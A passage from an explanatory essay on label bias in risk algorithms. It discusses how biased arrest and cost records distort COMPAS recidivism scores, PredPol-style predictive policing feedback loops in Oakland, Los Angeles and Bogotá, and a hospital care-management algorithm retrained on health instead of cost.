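These gaps are in the opposite direction from the gap for drugs. If these figures are right, arrests for assault and robbery understate Black people's offending relative to white people's.

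Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happen. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51% of the state's cases with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate helped produce a statewide gap in arrest rates of 20 percentage points.

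Fogliato and colleagues suggest two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders. Police may put less effort into solving less serious crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Differences in how departments record crimes could also contribute. The data do not show which explanation is right.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race by adjusting for the weapon, the location, the victim and other details. The estimated effect depended on which crimes they included, so a single number for it would be misleading. White offenders were generally more likely to be arrested when the victim was white, but this weakened or reversed when the victim was Black. An earlier study they cite found that when a Black and a white person committed a crime together, police were slightly more likely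 to arrest the Black partner.

These arrest rates also leave out crimes that police never hear about. In 2019, victims reported only about two in five violent crimes, and reporting is generally more common when the victim is Black. That difference in reporting could cancel out the gap in the table. If victims reported 36% of simple assaults by white offenders and 48% of those by Black offenders, multiplying by the arrest rates of 57% and 43% would show that about 21% of all simple assaults by each group led to an arrest.

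Florida was not among the 16 states, so the study cannot show which way arrests for violent crime are biased in Broward County. ProPublica's main measure also combined different offences. Drug arrests probably overstate Black people's share of offending, while assault arrests may understate it, and the total does not show which effect is larger.

### What this does to a risk score

Suppose one person in Memphis and another in Nashville each have a 40% chance of committing a simple assault that police hear about. At local arrest rates, the person in Memphis has a 10% chance of arrest and the person in Nashville a 22% chance. A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would tend to understate the risk of people in Memphis, most of whom are Black. Unequal policing can therefore make a tool either too lenient or too harsh towards Black defendants.

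The effect is smaller for people who offend often, because the label usually records only whether police arrest someone at least once. If each assault has an independent chance of leading to arrest, a person who commits five has a 78% chance of at least one arrest in Memphis and a 98% chance in Nashville. A designer therefore cannot correct a score by dividing it by the local arrest rate for each crime, because the correction also depends on how often people offend. That cannot be worked out from the police data, which do not identify individual offenders across crimes.

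Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) developed a method that estimates how much offending goes unobserved and uses that estimate to measure the bias in risk assessments. Another approach is to calculate how many unobserved offences would overturn a finding.

### How much hidden reoffending would change the verdict on COMPAS

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova took this second approach, known as sensitivity analysis. They call people who reoffend without a new arrest hidden recidivists. For simplicity, they assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that they catch every Black reoffender. They write α for the share of white defendants who are hidden recidivists, so that

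true white reoffending rate = recorded white rearrest rate + α.

If police also miss some Black reoffenders, α can be read as the additional hidden reoffending among white defendants. Nobody knows whether the hidden reoffenders had high or low scores, so the researchers considered every possibility.

COMPAS passes a standard test of calibration if α is zero. If α is 4%, it may fail, depending on which white defendants reoffended without being rearrested. If α is 7%, it may fail regardless of which defendants those were. ProPublica's figures imply that police rearrested about 39% of white defendants, so an α of 7% means that about 15% of white reoffenders escaped arrest. Evidence on drug arrests suggests a much larger gap in policing.

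A second test compares Black and white defendants at each score separately. COMPAS would fail it if there were 20 hidden recidivists and all of them had a score of 8. That is a worst case. Failing the test means that the difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference could still be small.

The same method can also weaken a finding of bias. Using Pennsylvania sentencing data, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova built a score that seemed to overstate white offenders' risk of rearrest. If 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest, the score could have been calibrated for reoffending.

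Their most surprising result concerns ProPublica's error rates. Some defenders of COMPAS attributed the gap in error rates between Black and white defendants to the difference in rearrest rates. If they are right and the two groups really reoffend equally often, the gap should shrink or disappear once the missing crimes are counted. An α of 12%, or 120 hidden recidivists among 1,000 white defendants, makes the reoffending rates equal. The table below uses ProPublica's rates to show the result under different assumptions about those 120 people.

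| | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| White defendants, no hidden recidivists | 23% | 48% |
| White defendants, 28 of the 120 had high scores | 23% | 55% |
| White defendants, 45 of the 120 had high scores | 19% | 51% |
| White defendants, 62 of the 120 had high scores | 16% | 48% |
| Black defendants | 45% | 28% |

In each of these cases, at least one of the error-rate gaps between white and Black defendants widens, because the false-positive gap narrows only if fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists had high scores, and the false-negative gap narrows only if more than 52% did. If both groups reoffended at equal rates, a calibrated tool could have equal error rates, but COMPAS would no longer be calibrated if so many white reoffenders were missing from the records.

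All of this assumes that police miss more white reoffenders than Black ones. That is plausible for drug offenses, but the data from the 16 states suggest the opposite for assault and robbery. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which repeats the COMPAS analysis with a more general method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can make sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading".

With fewer assumptions, the range of possible answers is very wide. In the records, COMPAS has a 69% chance of scoring a white defendant who was rearrested higher than one who was not. If α is 12%, its chance of scoring a true reoffender higher than a non-reoffender could be anywhere from 51%, barely better than a coin toss, to 84%.

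### A measured racial gap in COMPAS scores

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tried to measure the bias directly using 60,789 scores from ProPublica's data. They report that Black people's scores were 12.42% to 19.01% higher than those of otherwise similar people.

They used three methods to make the groups comparable. Weighting counts some people more than others, so that the Black and non-Black groups have, for example, the same mix of ages. Matching compares each Black person with a similar person of another race and discards people who have no close match. A causal forest uses many decision trees to group people with similar characteristics, then compares scores by race within each group.

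The size of the gap is unclear. The article's text gives percentages, but an appendix lists the estimates as 0.1242 to 0.1901 and describes the outcome as a score from 1 to 10. If the estimates are in points on that scale, they are only about 3% to 5% of the average score of 3.58.

More importantly, this is a gap in scores. One passage calls it a gap in recidivism rates, but the calculation does not use rearrests or crimes, so it cannot show how far arrests misstate crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call its similarity to an 11% racial gap that another study found in pretrial detention a strong indication that biased arrests are the cause. But gaps in different outcomes can be similar in size for unrelated reasons.

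The people being compared may also have differed in important ways. According to the article, the analysis controls for criminal history, but the variables it lists don't include past arrests, convictions or charges. They do include age, sex, marital status and whether the person was in jail or on probation.

COMPAS does not use race as a feature, so if a Black person and a white person who look similar in the data get different scores, they must differ on some feature the researchers did not account for. The most obvious candidate is criminal record.

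Suppose a tool gives everyone 3 points and adds 2 for a past arrest. Among people of the same age, sex and marital status, half of the Black people and 30% of the white people have a past arrest, so the average scores are 4.0 for Black people and 3.6 for white people. A researcher who leaves out past arrests will find a gap of 0.4 points between "otherwise similar" people. The gap would be the same whether police arrested Black people more readily or Black people had committed more crimes.

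Adjusting the comparison for past arrests can hide distortion completely. People with the same record get the same score, so the gap falls to zero even if biased policing produced every one of the extra arrests. Without that adjustment, however, a real difference in behaviour can look like distortion. ProPublica had the same difficulty. After adjusting for criminal history, later rearrest, age and gender, its reporters found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score. That gap must come from features they had not adjusted for, and it does not show whether those features reflect conduct or unequal treatment.

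### Amplification and the cost of fairness

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also claim that common models make the bias worse. In the COMPAS data, Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk. In the predictions of a logistic regression the researchers trained on those ratings, Black people were 2.66 times as likely as others to be rated high risk.

The model learned to imitate COMPAS's ratings, not to predict arrests, so the increase does not show that COMPAS amplified a bias in arrest data. A simpler possible cause is that the model predicts only the most likely rating for each person. For example, COMPAS might rate 60% of people with long records and 20% of people with short records as high risk. If half of Black people and a quarter of white people have long records, COMPAS rates 40% of Black people and 30% of white people as high risk. A model that predicts the most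 likely rating would label everyone with a long record high risk and everyone else low risk. It would therefore rate 50% of Black people and 25% of white people as high risk, which raises the ratio from 1.3 to 2.

This happens even if the model estimates every probability correctly and the police have treated everyone fairly, so it is not evidence of label bias. But it is a good reason for courts to use the probabilities themselves instead of a yes-or-no prediction.

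The article's other main claim is that fairness need not make predictions of crime less accurate, because arrests are a biased measure of crime. To explore this, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained models under a fairness constraint that required the same share of Black people as of other people to get a low-risk label. They then compared the predictions with rearrests over two years.

| | Ordinary model | Most constrained model |
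|---|---|---|
| Black people labelled low risk | 403 of 621 (65%) | 607 of 621 (98%) |
| Other people labelled low risk | 541 of 623 (87%) | 614 of 623 (99%) |
| Black people with a rearrest, labelled low risk | 107 of 262 (41%) | 250 of 262 (95%) |
| Other people with a rearrest, labelled low risk | 124 of 179 (69%) | 171 of 179 (96%) |

The constrained model made the groups nearly equal by labelling almost everyone low risk. It labelled only 20 of the 441 rearrested people high risk, so it would be little more useful to a court than having no tool. A second constraint, on error rates, was less drastic, but the number of rearrested Black people whom the model labelled low risk still rose from 62 to 133.

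Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that a missed rearrest is not necessarily a missed crime. This is true of wrongful arrests, and a court may not mind if the model fails to predict an arrest for a trivial offence. But if the bias arises because police overlook white offenders, the Black offenders they catch have still committed crimes. The most constrained model missed 143 more rearrests of Black people than the ordinary one, and the article does not report how many of those were for violence. Testing whether the constraint corrected for label bias would require a measure of crime that does not depend on arrests.

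### Choosing a narrower label

For a court that wants to prevent violence, arrest for a violent offense is still a better label than arrest for any offense, as Mayson suggested. But violent arrests are rare, which makes them hard to predict.

Suppose a tool labels as high risk half of the people who will have the event it predicts and 15% of those who will not. Among 1,000 people like those in Skeem and Lowenkamp's study, 270 will be rearrested for any offense. The tool labels 135 of them high risk, along with 110 others, so 55% of its high-risk labels are correct. Only 70 of the 1,000 will be rearrested for a violent offense. With the same error rates, the tool labels 35 of them high risk, along with 140 others, so only 20% of its high-risk labels are correct.

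Larson and colleagues found the same figure for COMPAS, whose predictions of violent reoffending were correct only 20% of the time. By the earlier cut-off rule, detaining people at a 20% risk makes sense only if preventing a violent crime does more than five times as much good as a detention does harm. A Marquette University Law School post on Skeem and Lowenkamp's paper asks whether a 21% chance of future violence could justify lengthening a convicted person's prison term.

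Rare events also make bias harder to detect. If 100 people have the same score and a true risk of 7%, the number of violent arrests among them will usually be between 2 and 12. An auditor with groups of that size could not reliably distinguish a risk of 6% from one of 9%, which was the difference between white and Black people in the federal data.

A county can get more cases by combining its data with other counties' data, but the combined data may mix places as different as Memphis and Nashville. Combining different crimes causes a similar problem. Police make an arrest in only about a quarter of known rapes, so a tool that predicts arrest for any violent crime will tend to understate the risk of people likely to commit rape. Fogliato and colleagues recommend either correcting for this or predicting one type of crime at a time, but predicting crimes separately would leave even fewer cases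 to learn from.

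## Drug arrests in Oakland: when predictions create the data that confirm them

COMPAS scores a defendant once, and the county finds out later whether police arrested that person again. Officers act on a patrol forecast the same day, and whatever they find becomes data for the next forecast. If past policing was biased, the forecast may add to the bias it inherits by sending officers back to places where they already made many arrests. The new arrests then make those places look even more criminal. Researchers call it amplification when using a model leaves the data or the decisions more biased than they were before.

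### Drug crime in Oakland

PredPol is a program that marks small squares on a city map for extra patrols. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, simulated what would have happened if police in Oakland, California, had used it to look for drug crime.

To estimate drug use without relying on police data, they combined a national health survey from 2011 with a synthetic population, a set of invented residents with the same demographic make-up as the real city. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland and varied mainly with population density. Drug arrests in 2010, however, were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland and the neighbourhoods around International Boulevard, which had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

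PredPol's formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives it for a single square on the map:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here λ(t) is the crime rate the program predicts at time t, and μ is the square's long-run background rate. The sum adds a temporary boost for each earlier crime, recorded at time tᵢ. The size of the boost depends on θ, and ω sets how quickly it fades. Race does not appear in the formula, but the program estimates everything in it from recorded crimes, so a square's forecast rises if officers look harder for drugs there.

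Lum and Isaac ran the program on Oakland's drug records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all three groups.

That result shows that the forecasts inherited bias, but it does not establish that they were more skewed than the arrest records, because it compares them with drug use. To look for amplification, Lum and Isaac reran the program, adding 20% to the recorded crimes in each square on days when the program targeted it. The predicted gap between targeted squares and the rest of the city grew wider than it had without the extra crimes. The 20% was an assumption, and the test measured how concentrated the forecasts became, not how the racial gap changed.

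Officers probably find more drug crime when they look for it. Isaac cites New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after the police changed strategy.

Critics objected that people do not always use drugs where they live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human rights group where Lum worked, replies that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the Oakland incidents were for possession, not selling. It adds that the feedback would occur even if the estimates of drug use were wrong. That is correct, but the racial comparison depends entirely on those estimates.

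PredPol defended itself by saying that it did not forecast drug crime. A company representative explained to the news site Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing*, that drug crimes "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". The company thus conceded that drug-crime data can reflect selective enforcement. Isaac answers that a PredPol lobbyist had offered drug-crime predictions to the San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013.

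### How a small difference grows

The feedback can occur even when districts have the same amount of crime. In this invented example, Riverside and Hillside have equal amounts of drug crime, but Riverside starts with 51 recorded drug arrests and Hillside with 49. The department has one patrol, which it sends each morning to the district with more recorded arrests. The patrol makes one drug arrest a day in whichever district it visits.

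| | Riverside arrests | Hillside arrests | Riverside's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 51 | 49 | 51% |
| After 50 days | 101 | 49 | 67% |
| After 150 days | 201 | 49 | 80% |
| After a year | 416 | 49 | 89% |

The patrol never goes to Hillside, so nobody learns that it would have made just as many arrests there. Every new arrest happens where the program predicted, so the forecasts would look perfect in an audit that compared them with new arrests.

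In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) study a less extreme rule, under which each district's chance of getting the patrol equals its share of the records. They represent the records as an urn with red balls for one district and black balls for the other. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the patrol goes to the matching district. If the patrol finds a crime, the urn gets another ball of the same colour.

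When the districts have equal crime, the share of red balls eventually settles, but not necessarily at one half. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. With 51 red and 49 black balls, the final share of red averages 51% and falls between about 41% and 61% in 95% of cases. With one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely. On average, then, this rule preserves the initial imbalance without amplifying it. But the department never learns that the districts have equal crime, and a few lucky finds early on can skew its patrols permanently.

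If crime rates differ at all, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and an 11% chance in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols, even though its fair share, in proportion to crime, would be 52%.

The busier district's share of the records can grow very slowly, though. If both districts start with 100 records, the busier one will typically reach a 60% share only after about 14,000 recorded crimes. The process is faster when the program discards old records, as PredPol does, because each new record then counts for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's Oakland data, giving each record a 1% chance of being deleted each day. The area with the most drug records had an estimated 3.69 incidents of drug use a day,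 and the area with the second most had 2.82. The first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, in proportion to its drug use, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving all of them.

Both versions assume that the police find every crime in the data themselves. But according to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses report around 80% of the crimes that police learn about, and officers on the scene report about 6%.

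Residents' reports weaken the feedback because they come in from both districts wherever the patrol goes. Suppose reports and patrol finds count equally, and both reflect the true crime rates r₁ and r₂. The first district's share of patrols, x, then settles where

x = (r₁ + xr₁) / (r₁ + r₂ + xr₁ + (1 − x)r₂).

The top of the fraction is the first district's reports plus its patrol finds, and the bottom is the total for both districts. With the two Oakland rates, x is about 60%, which is above the correct 56.7% but far below the 100% that patrol finds alone produce. The danger of runaway feedback is therefore greatest for offences that seldom have a victim to report them, such as drug possession.

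### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues also propose a correction that changes the data but not the forecasting program. When officers find a crime in one district, the department would add it to the data with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols.

If Riverside gets 90% of patrols and each patrol finds one crime, 100 patrols produce 90 finds in Riverside and 10 in Hillside. The department keeps 10% of the Riverside finds and 90% of the Hillside finds, leaving nine from each. In general, if x is Riverside's share of patrols, and r₁ and r₂ are the average finds per patrol in Riverside and Hillside, the expected number of new records per patrol is x × r₁ × (1 − x) for Riverside and (1 − x) × r₂ × x for Hillside. The patrol shares cancel out, so the records grow in the ratio r₁ to r₂. Residents' reports need separate treatment because they do not depend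 on where the patrol went.

In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn settled at the right split. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to PredPol itself, its forecasts still fluctuated, but around the right split.

The correction fails if police never visit one of the districts. Under the rule in the first example, Riverside gets every patrol, so the department would discard every find there. The records would stay at 51 and 49, and the patrol would keep visiting Riverside. A department that wants to learn about Hillside has to send somebody there, even when the forecast favours Riverside.

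The method also fails if officers behave differently in different places. Suppose crime is equal but officers in Riverside stop people more readily, so a patrol there makes two arrests for every one in Hillside. Riverside's share of the corrected data will settle at two-thirds. The method removes the bias that comes from where police go, but not from how they act there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work if discovered and reported crimes don't track the true crime rates.

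The urn also leaves out deterrence, which is the main reason for sending patrols to a predicted location. If officers in Riverside prevent burglaries that victims would have reported, recorded crime there falls and the next forecast may favour Hillside, so this kind of feedback corrects itself. A field experiment in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), used crimes whose reporting depends relatively little on whether police are nearby. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, report that officers there made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. With so few arrests, these patrols could hardly have created a feedback loop through arrest data.

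### The experiment in Los Angeles

The most direct evidence against amplification comes from *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018), which uses a randomised experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol when they had time. Either the algorithm that PredPol uses or a police analyst chose the boxes, at random by day, and officers did not know that there were two kinds of map. The patrols targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and the algorithm used reported crimes, not arrests.

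In the table, the first figure in each pair is for days with the analyst's map and the second is for days with the algorithm's map. The researchers adjusted North Hollywood's figures to account for its smaller number of algorithm days.

| Division | Black and Latino share of all arrests | Arrests inside the boxes | Reported crimes inside the boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 80%, 80% | 33, 61 | 221, 714 |
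| North Hollywood | 72%, 72% | 34, 57 | 485, 1,021 |
| Southwest | 96%, 97% | 102, 208 | 993, 1,937 |

The ethnic mix of arrests did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled under the algorithm, but so did reported crime, because the algorithm chose places with more of it. Arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill.

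This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm did not cause a large, immediate change in whom the Los Angeles police arrested. It is weaker evidence about arrests inside the boxes, which made up only about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days, so even a strong bias there would barely have changed a division's totals. Across the three divisions, arrests inside the boxes rose from 82 to 182 for Black people and from 20 to 32 for white people. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant difference in ethnic mix here either, but with so few arrests their test could have missed a moderate one.

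Also, the study compared the algorithm's forecasts with those of analysts, who may have been biased themselves. Brantingham and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether arrests were unfair under both methods, and that they had no data on stops and searches that did not end in arrest. They are pessimistic about forecasts that use arrests or discretionary offences, which Lum and Isaac studied.

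The experiment also could not test for a slow build-up of bias. The two kinds of map alternated at random in the same neighbourhoods, so any change in crime records caused by one day's patrols could affect the next day's map, whichever kind it was. A test of amplification would use the algorithm in some districts but not others for years. Akpinar and colleagues note that the researchers who ran the experiment had ties to PredPol, which is a reason for independent researchers to run such a test.

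### When victims supply the data

Replacing arrests with victims' reports removes much of the feedback, but victims report crime more often in some places than in others. Akpinar and colleagues studied the effect of these differences in Bogotá, Colombia, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents on whether they have been victims of crime and whether they told the police. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who reported a crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

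In the district of Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims of crime and 13% of those victims reported it to the police, so about 2.3% of residents reported a crime. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims and 28% of those victims reported it, or about 3.6% of residents. Police records would therefore show more crime per resident in Kennedy, although people in Usaquén were more likely to be victims.

The researchers simulated six years of crimes that matched the survey and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the reported ones. Each day it picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts, about 6% of the city. It picked 20% of the correct number of squares in Usaquén and 126% in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where 15% of victims went to the police, needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy for the model to select it. A simple moving average of past crimes produced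 similar errors, so the problem was not specific to PredPol's formula. The simulation included no patrols and therefore no feedback, so the errors came entirely from label bias.

The survey gives each district's reporting rate, so a designer can try to correct the district's forecast by dividing it by that rate. In the simulation, this brought the number of squares selected in most districts close to the true number, but the model often selected the wrong squares. For example, two squares might each have ten crimes in a district where victims report 20% of crimes. By chance, one square may have one report and the other three. Dividing by 20% gives estimates of five and fifteen, which average to the correct ten but are wrong for both squares. A better correction would require a separate survey of every small area, which few cities could afford.

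Without a survey, a police department can at most look for signs that crime is missing from its data. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) describes a method that compares an area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. The method can identify places that deserve a closer look, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing.

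Akpinar and colleagues cite an American study in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial combinations. A forecast based on reported assaults could therefore send too many patrols to Black neighbourhoods, even if residents made every report. Policing may also affect how often victims report crime. Isaac cites a study of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per resident was associated with a 1.54% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. That link is much weaker than the one between patrols and drug arrests, but it could still allow predictions to influence the data from victims' reports.

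### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

There is little evidence from real deployments. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) analysed predictions that PredPol had issued and found more of them in areas with fewer white residents. Police in Elgin, Illinois, had already stopped using the software, and their deputy chief likened it to "policing bias-by-proxy". Without a measure of true crime, the analysis cannot show how much of the disparity in predictions was distortion rather than a reflection of real differences in crime.

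Reviewers still disagree about whether the forecasts reduce crime. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime programmes, says the Los Angeles algorithm reduced crime significantly more than the analysts did. Brantingham and colleagues estimate that the algorithm reduced crime by 7.4% and the analysts by 3.5%, but say these estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better. A trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence of any reduction.

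Giving up the software might not end the feedback. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore, where police began using predictive tools around 2018. They compared predictive policing with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers wherever past crime was highest. Both methods produced feedback loops. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. In some versions trained on all recorded crime, the loop sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods. Semsar and colleagues recommend that each city run such a simulation before adopting a system, because results from Oakland may not hold elsewhere.

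Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The ban does not generally cover forecasts of where crime will happen, such as PredPol's.

Police in the United States also use predictions to choose whom to stop. A September 2026 Techdirt post on predictive policing describes an investigation by the news site 404 Media into secretive Border Patrol units. These units analyse Americans' financial activity and pass leads to local police, who pull over drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. What officers discover in these stops depends on the prediction, so a model retrained on those discoveries would be open to the feedback that Ensign and colleagues describe.

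*Policing and AI*, from the research network SPRITE+ Hub, lists predicting crime hot spots among the AI projects that British police already have under way. The government wants to buy police technology centrally through a new National Police Service, and on 25 November 2026 the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into whether such technology delivers its intended benefits, according to UK Parliament's *New inquiry* (2026). Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI* calls for compulsory independent testing before police use any AI system on the public. It also calls for continued monitoring afterwards, which would be needed to detect a bias that grows with use.

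## A hospital care programme: changing what the model predicts and what it is told

Courts and police departments use arrest as a label because they rarely have a better record of crime. Hospitals have much better records of illness, and in one case researchers used those records to find a label bias, measure it and remove most of it.

"High-risk care management" programmes give patients with complicated illnesses extra appointments and help from nurses. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use algorithms to decide who needs them most. They apply such algorithms to about 200 million people in the United States each year, by industry estimates. A high score here leads to help instead of detention, so a biased label harms a group by making its scores too low.

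### Equal costs and unequal health

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the largest of these algorithms at an academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider the rest of the top 45%.

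At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Clinic measurements and laboratory tests also showed that, at the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes and anaemia.

The developer had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race as a feature. The scores were well calibrated as forecasts of cost. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients.

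Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending on a white patient and $2,000 on a Black patient. A predicted cost of $10,000 then corresponds to four conditions in a white patient and five in a Black patient. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would miss this difference, just as one who compares a courtroom tool's scores only with rearrests can miss a bias in policing.

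Every patient in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that distrust and discrimination also contribute. They cite a trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. The pattern of spending fits these explanations. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

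### Retraining the model on health

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have made those exact swaps, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the scores were meant to forecast.

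A developer can retrain a model. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models, again without race as an input, and changed only the label. They fitted the models to two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
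|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. It had little effect on how well the model identified patients with avoidable costs. Care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies, so a hospital that cared only about those savings should have used avoidable cost as its label. It would also have selected more Black patients than it did using total cost.

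The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The company and the researchers then kept the same features and training method but had the model predict an index that combined cost and health, instead of cost alone. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

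Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, but they had not corrected the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, 18.3% would have been Black, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

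The remedy worked because the hospital's records already contained a better measure of the true outcome. Mayson objects to adjusting a biased model because designers rarely know how large the distortion is. Here the developer did not need to know, because it could stop predicting the distorted quantity. The case also supports Mayson's view that leaving race out of a model does little if the label is unequal. All the models left race out, and their selections still differed greatly.

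Chronic conditions are an imperfect measure of need, however. Patients who see doctors less often are likely to have more undiagnosed illness, so the new label may still understate Black patients' needs. The hospital also assumed that the sickest patients would benefit most from the programme, but these may be different patients.

Keeping the biased label and adding a fairness constraint would have been less reliable. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that most constraints failed in simulations of biased lending data because they were calculated from the biased label. Requiring equal selection rates removed the disparities completely when the bias shifted the label by a fixed amount, but this does not hold for biased labels in general.

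Health researchers have since looked for ways to catch a bad label before anyone uses the model. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) recommends that those who publish medical data flag proxy labels, such as cost used to measure need. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) proposes a score for how readily a model can learn from each group's data. The score differed by 0.47 between Black and white patients when total cost defined the high-risk group, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when chronic conditions defined it. Such a score can help a designer choose between available labels, but it would help little if all of them were biased in the same way.

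### When an extra feature makes the model worse

If no better label exists, a designer can still choose which features to give the model. When the label is biased, a feature can improve predictions of the label and still worsen predictions of the true outcome, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found with neighbourhood as the feature and arrest as the label. The usual advice is to include every available feature, because those that carry no information will get little weight, but this can fail when the label is biased.

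This invented example adds numbers to their comparison of two people with equal arrest records, one of whom lives in a heavily policed area. Two areas have 1,000 residents each. In both areas, half the residents never offend, and the other half each have an 80% chance of offending in any year. Police arrest 75% of offenders in the first area and 25% in the second. The table covers the residents who were not arrested last year.

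| People with no arrest last year | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 700 | 900 |
| Of whom sometimes offend | 200 | 400 |
| Will offend this year | 160 (23%) | 320 (36%) |
| Police will arrest this year | 120 (17%) | 80 (9%) |

In the heavily policed area, a clean record is stronger evidence that someone did not offend, because most people who offended there last year have an arrest on file. Residents with clean records there are therefore less likely to offend than those in the other area, but more likely to be arrested. A model that predicts arrest without using the area gives everyone in the table a risk of 12.5%. If the designer adds the area, the scores become 17% for the heavily policed area and 9% for the other. They are now accurate for arrest, but the group that is less likely to offend gets the higher score.

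To state the rule, let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the label, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that the designer might add. Cov(Y, Z | X) is the covariance of Y and Z among people with the same X. It is positive if people with a higher Z tend to have a higher Y, and negative if they tend to have a lower one. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that if the model's prediction is linear in Z, the designer should leave Z out whenever, on average across X,

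Cov(Y′, Z | X) and Cov(Y, Z | X) have opposite signs.

In the example, Z is the level of policing. Among people with clean records, Z covaries positively with arrest and negatively with crime.

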